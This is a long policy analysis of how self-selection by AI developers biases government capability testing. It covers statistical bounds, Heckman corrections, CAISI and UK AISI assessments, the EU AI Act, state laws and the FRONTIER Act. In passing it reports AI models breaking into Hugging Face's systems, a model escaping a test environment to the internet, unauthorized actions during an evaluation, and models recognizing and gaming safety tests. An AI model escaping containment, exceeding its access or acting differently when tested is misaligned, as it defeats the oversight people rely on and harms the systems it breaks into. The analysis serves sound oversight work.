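Selection bias is the error that arises when observed cases differ systematically from unobserved ones. Officials who test only the models that developers bring them face it even if nobody means to hide anything. The size of the error depends on which models are missing and what the officials want to know.

### Ten models, some of them missing

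Suppose ten leading models would score 50, 55, 60 and so on up to 95 on a perfect test of hacking ability. Their average is 72.5. If the developers of the two best models don't seek a designation, officials see an average of 67.5 and a best score of 85. If only the developers of the four best models seek one, officials see the true best score of 95, but they also see an average of 87.5 and learn nothing about the other six models.

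| Models the government sees | Average | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 72.5 | 95 |
| All but the two best | 67.5 | 85 |
| All but the two weakest | 77.5 | 95 |
| Only the four best | 87.5 | 95 |
| Only those scoring 75, 80 and 85 | 80 | 85 |

The last row is probably closest to the American program. The framework concentrates on the top products of a few companies, so officials miss the weaker models. But those companies can keep their newest models in-house, so officials may miss the strongest ones too. Officials would then overestimate the average capability and underestimate the maximum.

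Leaving out the strongest models does the most damage to an estimate of what the frontier can do. A power company preparing for AI-assisted attacks has to plan for the strongest model an attacker might use, so the average is of little help. Leaving out the two weakest models shifts the average by the same 5 points as leaving out the two strongest, but the maximum stays correct. Random absences would also do less harm. If two of the ten models were missing by chance, the best would be one of them only 20 percent of the time, whereas adverse selection by capability removes it every time.

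The weaker models matter more for other questions. To count the products on the market that would help a novice attack a hospital, an official also needs to see the small labs' models.

### What can officials honestly conclude?

The economist Charles Manski began developing a cautious way to handle missing data in the late 1980s. The analyst works out the answer for the lowest and highest values the missing data could take, then reports the whole range instead of guessing the values.

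Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it scores 75 or more, and the two best models are unseen. Three of the eight visible models pass that threshold, so officials might report a share of 37.5 percent. But the two unseen models might both pass, or neither might, so all officials know is that between three and five of the ten pass. The true share lies between 30 and 50 percent. In general, if a fraction m of all models is unseen and a fraction p of the visible ones passes, the true share lies between these two values:

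(1 − m)p and (1 − m)p + m

The range is always as wide as the missing fraction, which is 20 percentage points in this example. The true share is 50 percent, at the top of the range, because the missing models are the strongest.

The same method works for the average. If scores can run from 0 to 100, the average of the ten lies between 54 and 74. Officials can narrow that range by assuming that the absent models are, on average, at least as capable as the visible ones. This gives 67.5 to 74, which includes the true average of 72.5. But suppose the absent models were the two weakest, from small labs that found the paperwork too expensive. The same assumption would then give 77.5 to 82, which excludes the true average. Manski often warned that stronger assumptions produce sharper but less credible answers.

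Bounds are least useful for estimating the maximum. With the two best models unseen, the true maximum could be anywhere from 85 to 100. Even one unseen model leaves the upper bound at 100, the top of the scale.

Officials also need to know how many models they have not tested. If three of the eight models they tested passed and twelve others exist, the share of all models that would pass could be anywhere from 15 to 75 percent. Officials cannot get the number of untested models from a list of companies, because one company can have several unreleased models.

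### Why is a statistical correction fragile?

James Heckman proposed a more ambitious method in "Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error" (1979). Economists often use it to study wages, which they can observe only for people who have jobs. If people with poor wage offers tend to stay at home, the average wage of workers overstates what people could earn on average. Heckman's method estimates how likely each person is to work, using facts known about both workers and non-workers, and then uses that likelihood to correct the wage estimate.

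In the simplest case, applied to AI models, the relationship is:

average among participants = true average + ρ × σ × λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of scores among all models, λ depends only on the participation rate, and ρ is the correlation between a model's score and its developer's willingness to join. ρ ranges from −1, when willingness depends only on capability and falls as capability rises, to +1, when it depends only on capability and rises with it.

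In the ten-model example, σ is about 14.4, and λ is about 0.35 when 80 percent of models take part, so their product is about 5. The correction to the average also depends on ρ, which officials cannot observe. If they see an average of 67.5 and believe ρ is −1, they add 5 points and get 72.5, the right answer. If they believe ρ is 0, they leave the average alone. If they believe ρ is +1, they subtract 5 points and get 62.5.

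To estimate it well, they would need something that affects whether a developer joins but has no other connection with its model's ability. An invitation to the White House briefing of August 2026 wouldn't work, because officials invited companies partly for the strength of their models. Employing people with security clearances might make joining easier, but large companies are more likely to employ them and also tend to build better models. Without a suitable factor, the estimate depends on assumptions about the exact statistical shape of the data.

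The method also needs many cases. With eight participants and two absentees, almost any trait the absentees share will appear to explain their absence. If both are young companies that sell mainly abroad, the data cannot show whether age, foreign sales or something else kept them away. If one of them later decides to take part, the estimate may no longer hold. Even a perfect correction of this kind recovers only the average, but officials worried about the frontier need to know the maximum.

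### Thresholds, trends and false comfort

The NSA director has to decide how much hacking ability makes a model a covered frontier model. Suppose officials want the label to cover every model within 5 points of the best one. If they had scores for all ten models, they would set the threshold at 90 and label two. Without scores for the two best, they would set it at 80. The developers of the models scoring 80 and 85, who cooperated, would then face scrutiny that officials had meant for the frontier, while the developers of the two strongest models would face none.

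An incomplete sample can also make the test less informative. If officials choose tasks that are just hard enough for a model scoring 85, models at 90 and 95 may both get full marks. Officials could not then tell how far ahead the strongest model was, even if its developer later sought a designation.

Changes in participation can look like changes in technology. If the developer of the best model joins in the second year and no model has improved, the highest visible score rises from 85 to 95. The reverse mistake, missing real progress, is more dangerous. Suppose every model improves at hacking by 5 points, but the developers of the two best visible models leave. The remaining six now score from 55 to 80. The average visible score is still 67.5 and the highest has fallen from 85 to 80, so the frontier appears to have slipped back.

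Good results from careful labs can also mislead officials about the rest of the industry. Suppose attackers get past the safeguards of six careful labs in 5 percent of attempts and those of four careless labs in 40 percent. The average across all ten is 19 percent, but if only the careful labs seek designation, officials see 5 percent and may conclude that the industry's safeguards work well.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much safeguards can differ between models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. Anyone who had studied only those American models would have expected more refusals.

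### Which models does the government not see?

Five kinds of model are largely missing from the program, for different reasons.

| Missing models | Why the program misses them | When officials could test them without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | The framework excludes them | Once anyone can download them |
| Closed foreign models | Their developers have little reason to work with the US government | After public release |
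| Models for internal use | The review window depends on a planned release | Probably never |
| Smaller labs' models | Officials left many of these labs out, or the costs deterred them | After public release |
| Early versions | Officials want models that are close to release | Probably never |

Developers' own publications do little to fill the gap on foreign models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 (3.6 percent), and only nine had them by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the count includes years when few developers anywhere published them.

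Models for internal use are the most worrying gap, because a company's strongest model is often unreleased. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing, and that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by them between July 9 and July 13. Officials might have heard much less about what those models could do if they had stayed inside OpenAI's own systems.

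Officials miss early versions partly because they asked for near-final models, which a developer's staff may already have used for months. If the best score rises by 2 points a month and officials see each model four months after its developer starts using it, their estimate of the best score will always be 8 points too low, even if every developer cooperates.

### Testing models without consent

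Officials do not always need a developer's permission to test a model. CAISI published tests of several DeepSeek models in September 2025. It then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that November. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on a DeepSeek model CAISI had already evaluated.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's parameters from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It checked the setup by reproducing two scores that Z.ai had published. One of CAISI's hacking tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 57.2 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall hacking ability to be about the same as that of Opus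 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. Z.ai had published no hacking results, so CAISI's tests gave the government information that the developer had not volunteered.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reached a similar result. It estimates that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks and the 7-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks.

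As long as that gap lasts, officials lose little information about the maximum by excluding open-weight models from the framework. But these models are tested after release, which is too late to prevent or delay it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and users can strip out its safeguards. Defenders can still use the results to learn what to prepare for.

These tests also don't show officials where the closed frontier is going. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. An official who tried to estimate the capabilities of an American lab's secret model from the best Chinese open model would be relying on technology several months old.

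### What do outside tests miss?

Faster assessments are less detailed. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published results a week later, before the model's parameters were available. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run. They based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

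CAISI took longer with GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the model on June 16. CAISI's report is dated July 8 but cites Z.ai's stock-market value on July 17, so CAISI probably published it at least a month after the release. On August 14 Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, which narrowed the gap with American models in cyber defense, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. By then, CAISI's July results had described Z.ai's best model for about a month.

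The government's picture also depends on which statistic it uses. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Officials who wanted to know what it could do at its best would learn more from that one success than from the average. The institutes concluded from the success that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access.

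AISI thinks its results slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. Small differences in method can also change the scores. The two official assessments of July 2026 scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 and 24 percent on ExploitBench.

CAISI needed the American labs' cooperation for the American half of these comparisons. To measure the full hacking ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it used versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. If the labs stopped cooperating, CAISI could still test Chinese open-weight models thoroughly, but it would be harder to tell how far they were behind the American models.

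A hacking score also doesn't measure how a model behaves when nobody asks it to attack anything. In August a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, cited the escape in a letter as a danger of leaving CAISI without a permanent director.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. For example, the written reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a statement that a scenario was probably fictional. This problem also affects tests done with the developer's consent, but an outside tester is less likely to spot it in a closed model if the developer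 hides the model's reasoning.

Public benchmarks are quicker, but developers choose which results to publicize. V4 Pro was about 2 months behind the leading American models by DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI (2026) estimated the gap at about 8 months, using a set of tests it had fixed in advance, some of them private. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a public science test, close to GPT-5.5's 96, but only 44 percent on CAISI's private programming test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. Private tests are more informative because developers may have trained their models on material that includes the answers to public ones.

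But officials cannot correct published scores by always subtracting a few points, because a developer that wanted to reassure a regulator would pick tests that made its model look weak.

Spies could in principle learn that a foreign lab has an unreleased model, or obtain its test results. Purchases of chips and electricity also show roughly how much computing a developer could devote to training, though not what the finished model can do. But the NSA's job is to collect foreign intelligence, and American law generally forbids it to target American companies without a court order. Spying is therefore least useful for learning about the leading labs.

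Finally, some gaps in the evidence come from the testers. AISI suspended its riskiest hacking tests after the evaluation in which it counted 19 unauthorized actions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on October 1, reports that the institute could resume most testing only that week. One of the best sources of independent evidence therefore did less testing for about two months, for reasons unrelated to any developer's decision to join.

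### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

Outsiders depend on what the testers publish, and continued publication became less certain in June 2026. On June 9 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* names the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. It adds that some in the administration thought the new executive order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

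Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on June 26. Budd (2026) asked them to let CAISI continue its work alongside the NSA and to publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

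The halt was partial. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, lists assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all published after the reported order. The newest listed evaluation devoted to an American model dates from before June 2025, when the center was renamed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too sweeping but fits the record on American models.

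The published reports may also be less complete than earlier ones. Khanna cites reports that CAISI has dropped its findings on propaganda and censorship from its latest assessments of Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study both in its AI plan. In May, the Commerce Department removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

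These decisions add a second round of selection, because officials choose which results to publish after developers choose which models to show the government. Most official tests the public now sees are of Chinese models, which trail the frontier and have weaker safeguards. Recent American scores appear mainly as comparisons in those reports. A reader could easily conclude that the dangerous models are all foreign, even though American models scored higher on hacking in the same tests.

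Secrecy could still improve the government's own view if it makes developers more willing to take part, as the FDA's experience with food companies suggests. Publishing details of a hacking test could also help attackers, or let developers train their models to pass it. But if outsiders can't examine the methods, a badly chosen threshold or a test that is too easy may go unnoticed for longer.

In August, five senators asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, in what role and under what legal authority (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). They also warned that an unpredictable process would push customers towards Chinese models. If that happened, more of the AI in daily use would come from developers outside the program.

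A compromise would be to publish totals without naming any model. Outsiders currently cannot calculate even Manski's wide bounds for unreleased American models, because they don't know how many exist, how many the government has tested or how many of those passed its threshold.

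## How could a government correct for self-selection?

Officials could require developers to come forward, search for those that don't, or make coming forward less risky. These remedies reach different developers. A review deadline does little to bring in a small lab that never saw the terms, and simplifying the form won't do much to reassure a lab that fears officials will block its model.

| Remedy | Developers it could bring in | Main cost | How it could fail |
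|---|---|---|---|
| A legal duty to notify | Known labs that prefer to stay silent | Paperwork for companies, enforcement for officials | The legal threshold misses some dangerous models |
| A search for non-filers | Labs that officials have overlooked | Investigators, and intrusion into private companies | A model that stays inside a company leaves few traces |
| Deadlines, published criteria and limits on restrictions | Labs that fear how officials will use the results | Officials lose some freedom to act | Developers do not believe the promises |
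| Assessors outside the security agencies | Labs that distrust the NSA's judgment | Extra time, and more people with access to the model | Labs that fear the final decision still stay away |

### Notification under the EU AI Act

The European Union has its own capability designation. Its AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The law presumes a model is this capable once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic (Rijo, *Explaining frontier model*, 2026).

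The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that the model doesn't pose a systemic risk despite the computing that went into it. If the Commission discovers a model that the developer didn't report, it can designate the model on its own initiative. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new evidence. A developer that doesn't notify the Commission is therefore breaking the law, even if it is an American or Chinese company selling such a model in Europe.

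It is unclear how many models developers have notified the European Commission about. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes information it has received and "technical compliance dialogues" it has held since August 2025, but gives no count. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Outsiders could compare such a list with independent counts. By June 2025, for example, the research group Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers that were at or above the EU threshold.

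The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests without naming the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

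More than 30 developers received requests. A Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), adds that the questions about copyright went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with officials. If so, the Commission treated absence from the talks as a reason for closer scrutiny, which is the response that leaves companies worse off for staying silent in economic models of disclosure.

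On September 11, after the summer's break-ins by AI models, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the break-ins and about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). An open letter summarized in the newsletter still urged EU leaders to follow up those questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, so the Commission had apparently not yet taken those steps.

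The letter also identifies a weakness in compulsory notification, which is that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A developer can avoid notifying by understating its computing use, and the signers want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, adds that developers still partly decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the labs, which would make false declarations harder but be far more intrusive than requiring a form.

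Unreleased models are a larger gap. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before companies place them on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). An article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), argues that this makes it uncertain whether the main duties cover models like those that broke into Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that incident reportable under the Act but warns that future ones may not be. The duty to notify in advance covers models that a company intends to sell, so the exemption probably matters most for models that a company plans to keep to itself, which officials in the American program are also least likely to see.

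### State laws and computing thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent. And they must regularly send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, so the law covers models that a review tied to release would miss.

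*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while giving officials the means to check it. The description also fits New York's RAISE Act, which uses the same computing and revenue thresholds and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state has already opened registration for large developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). These developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A complete register would give officials a list of companies that ought to be reporting, so officials could notice which ones were not.

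Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to company records could find a powerful model that its developer had not mentioned. Huxiu (虎嗅网) notes that the law lists development among the activities it covers, although its main disclosure duties still begin at deployment.

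Lawmakers like computing thresholds because a developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross one. A developer can also hardly claim not to know how much computing it paid for, whereas it could remain ignorant of its model's hacking ability by not testing it.

However, the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to capability. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". A developer can arrange its training to stay under the line, use better methods to get more capability from the same computing, or add abilities after the main training run with little extra computing. Suppose a certain level of hacking ability once took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and better methods have cut that by two thirds. A new model with the same ability would need only 4 × 10²⁵, so it would cross the EU line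 but not the one in California and New York. Lowering the American line would catch it, along with many harmless models. De Mooy would use computing only to decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities.

Revenue thresholds exempt small companies, but they also exempt well-funded labs that have a powerful model and no product to sell. California and New York would not count such a lab as a large developer.

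### Searching for those who did not file

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury secretary chairs, examines whether foreign investments in American businesses threaten national security. Most investors can choose whether to file a deal for review, but the committee also searches for deals that nobody filed. If it clears a deal, it generally can't reopen the case unless the parties gave it false or incomplete information or seriously broke conditions they had agreed to. Lawyers call this protection a safe harbor. An unfiled deal doesn't have it, so the government can force the investor to sell years later.

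ByteDance, a Chinese company, took that risk when it bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017 without filing. It merged the app into TikTok the next year. CFIUS opened a review in 2019, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to give up the assets behind TikTok's American business. The order led to years of litigation and negotiation.

In 2018 Congress made filing compulsory for some deals, including certain investments in makers of critical technologies and some investments by foreign governments. The same law required CFIUS to set up a process for finding unfiled deals. Its staff search news reports and commercial databases and take tips from the public. Investors that skip a compulsory filing can face a fine as large as the value of the deal.

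CFIUS received 233 full notices and 109 shorter declarations in 2023, according to its annual report to Congress. Its staff considered thousands of potential unfiled deals that year, formally examined 60 and asked for a filing in 13 cases. In 2022 they examined 84 and asked for 11. This suggests that most deals the staff formally examine do not need a filing, but the figures don't show how many risky deals the staff missed.

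An AI version would give cleared developers some protection and employ staff to look for unreviewed models, who could follow up on large chip purchases, employee tips and customer complaints. The EU has tools for some of this. In August it opened confidential channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on other developers' models, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

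A search would also produce evidence about the developers that stay away, if officials could test the models they found. Investigators tend to pursue suspicious cases, which would make unreviewed models look worse than they are. Choosing some models at random would avoid that bias. If 20 models met a computing threshold without a review and officials tested 5 of them at random, the average score of those 5 would be an unbiased estimate of the average for all 20, regardless of why their developers stayed away. But there would be only a 25 percent chance that the strongest of the 20 was among those tested. Random tests would also need a law giving officials access, since a developer with something to hide would refuse a voluntary test.

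Copying CFIUS would be difficult for two reasons. An acquisition is easier to detect because it produces a new owner and contracts, while the only outside sign of a model used inside a company may be higher electricity use. A deal also stays the same after clearance, but people keep discovering what a model can do, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A safe harbor for AI models would therefore have to allow for new evidence, which would make it less valuable than the one CFIUS offers. It could still stop officials from restricting a model over test results they had already seen and accepted.

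### Making it less risky to ask

De Mooy proposes that the government publish which kinds of ability make a model covered, even if the tests stay secret. Similarly, export officials have long published technical limits for encryption and computer hardware, so companies can tell whether the rules apply, while the government keeps its assessment methods classified. De Mooy would also set a maximum length for the review, with release as the default when time runs out. Each review would end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, with written reasons, and developers could appeal to a different authority.

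These changes might attract developers that fear restrictions, even if officials kept the power to impose them. In the earlier example, the lab with weaker safeguards stayed out because it would gain 90 and lose 130, including an expected loss of 100 from restrictions. If time limits and a right of appeal halved that expected loss, the lab's total losses would fall to 80, and it would join.

Deadlines could also backfire. If the NSA had not finished its tests by the thirtieth day, officials would have to either accept the release of a model they did not understand or use another power, such as export controls, to stop it. If they regularly stopped releases this way, developers would no longer trust the deadline. Published criteria would help honest developers prepare, but dishonest developers could use them to learn how weak their models had to look.

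Another reward De Mooy suggests is letting companies tell customers that a model completed the 30-day review. This would appeal to developers with products to sell but do nothing for a lab that keeps its model in-house.

Aviation has a working example of a promise not to penalize candor. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and it removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The promise does not cover accidents or crimes. It helps that NASA has no power to punish the people who report to it.

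CAISI could play a role like NASA's for AI developers if other agencies agreed not to use the reports it receives against them except in an emergency. However, NASA warns that its reports can't establish how common a problem is, because people choose whether to send them. If developers were more candid, officials would learn more about those that come forward, but not how the others differ.

The Federation of American Scientists proposal would change who does the testing. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These nonprofit centers already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. They do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, so they would have no stake in the result. Government agencies would still make the final decision,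 and NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners.

This plan could catch mistakes in the NSA's tests, and the published criteria would help smaller companies judge what the program offers their customers. It would also add a step to the review. A developer that trusts the NSA's competence but fears what officials will do with a bad result would have no more reason to apply than before. The centers are independent of the AI industry but work for the government, so their involvement might not reassure a company in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was.

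### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would combine several of these remedies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and give companies more duties as they grow.

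The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without registering with a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, who would publish a list of registered companies. The registration form would identify a company, its owners and its contacts but not its models, so the list could help reveal an unregistered company but not an undisclosed model.

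The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. A developer counts as large only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so the fine would be at most about 1 percent of its average annual AI spending. That may be enough, because registering costs little and a company of that size would be hard to hide. The penalty for withholding other required reports could reach $1 million a day.

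Other parts of the bill cover models that companies don't release. Large developers would send the under secretary a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier, which would have access to unredacted records and report at least every six months. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

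The secretary could then suspend work on the model or restrict its use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June 2026, when Fable 5 went offline because of a letter without specific details. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, though officials might still use export controls if they gave a different reason.

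Some developers would not be fully covered. To count as large, a company must meet both a spending test and a revenue test, set at $50 million over three years. A lab that had spent $5 billion on a model for its own use and sold almost nothing would not have to register or send the regular summaries, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing.

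The bill would stop states from imposing their own requirements on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. Its sponsors want a uniform national standard to prevent "a patchwork of state regulations", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. State attorneys general could still choose to receive some of the federal reports and help enforce the law.

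The bill's prospects look poor for now. Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee during the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### What compulsion could damage

Compulsory filing costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. A report that takes $2 million of staff time uses 4 percent of a $50 million budget but 0.02 percent of a $10 billion one. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as all these American laws partly do, but the government then learns less about them. Asking small companies only whether they have crossed a computing threshold would cost little and still identify those that have.

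Requiring developers to submit their models would also give more power to the NSA, or whichever agency ran the program, because developers could no longer avoid a biased decision by staying out. The FRONTIER Act would put the Commerce Department in charge instead, but that department imposed the export controls on Anthropic. Moving power out of a security agency is therefore a weak safeguard without hearings and court review.

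Every additional report is something a spy could steal or a careless official could leak. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials who need the information, but each attorney general who opted in would hold another copy. Officials could reduce the risk by testing sensitive models on the developer's premises and keeping only the results, but they would then depend more on the developer's equipment and cooperation.

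A legal duty might also make companies less open. CAISI receives versions of models with safeguards removed because companies choose to provide them. If they faced fines for incomplete answers, they might put lawyers in charge and answer only what the law required. The EU offers an early test. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, describes officials' approach before August 2026 as very cooperative and the first formal request as "not as simple as the title may suggest". But the Commission plans to continue informal talks and use its formal powers only when talks are not enough. The objection will look stronger if developers start refusing to talk informally.

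A duty to disclose test results can also discourage testing, as Matthews and Postlewaite's model predicts. Lawmakers can counter this by requiring the tests too. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk, but a company that wanted a reassuring result could still test halfheartedly.

Some critics would leave the matter to the companies. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the pledge that six companies signed in September "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but acknowledges that other questions remain unanswered. Others think Congress is too timid. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan did too little to counter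 the dangers of advanced AI.

### Counting the developers that did not ask

The government could reveal much about self-selection without publishing test results or requiring developers to submit models. De Mooy asks for annual figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Those figures cover only the participants, so the government would also have to publish how many developers and models were eligible.

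Officials would have to define eligibility by something they can observe without testing, such as the amount of computing used to train a model. New York's register could supply a first list of companies in 2027, but not of their models. Epoch AI's 2025 count found 12 developers with 33 models above the EU's threshold. If 9 of those developers had asked for a determination on at least one model, participation would look high at 75 percent. But if they had asked about only 11 models in total, the government would have heard about only a third of the models.

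A low participation rate does not prove adverse selection, because the models whose developers did not seek the designation may be the weaker ones. One more piece of information about each model would help a government tell whether adverse selection has occurred.

| Computing used in training | Eligible models | Developer asked for a determination | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations | 25 | 10 | 40% |
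| More than 10²⁶ operations | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| All | 33 | 11 | 33% |

In this invented example, developers were much less likely to seek a designation for the models that took the most computing. This pattern would be a warning sign but not proof, because a random choice of 11 models would include at most one of the eight largest about 16 percent of the time.

Officials could check for adverse selection by capability more directly once the models were on the market, by running the same hacking tests on all of them. They could then compare the models whose developers had sought the designation with those whose developers had not. If the second group repeatedly scored higher, the program would be missing the models it was meant to find. The results would come too late to delay those releases, but officials could use them to decide whether to change the program's terms.

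It would not cover models that companies never release, so officials would need each developer to report at least how many of those it had above the threshold. With so few developers, even a simple table might reveal which company had not sought the designation. The government could publish the totals once a year and give the breakdown to the congressional committees that oversee the program.
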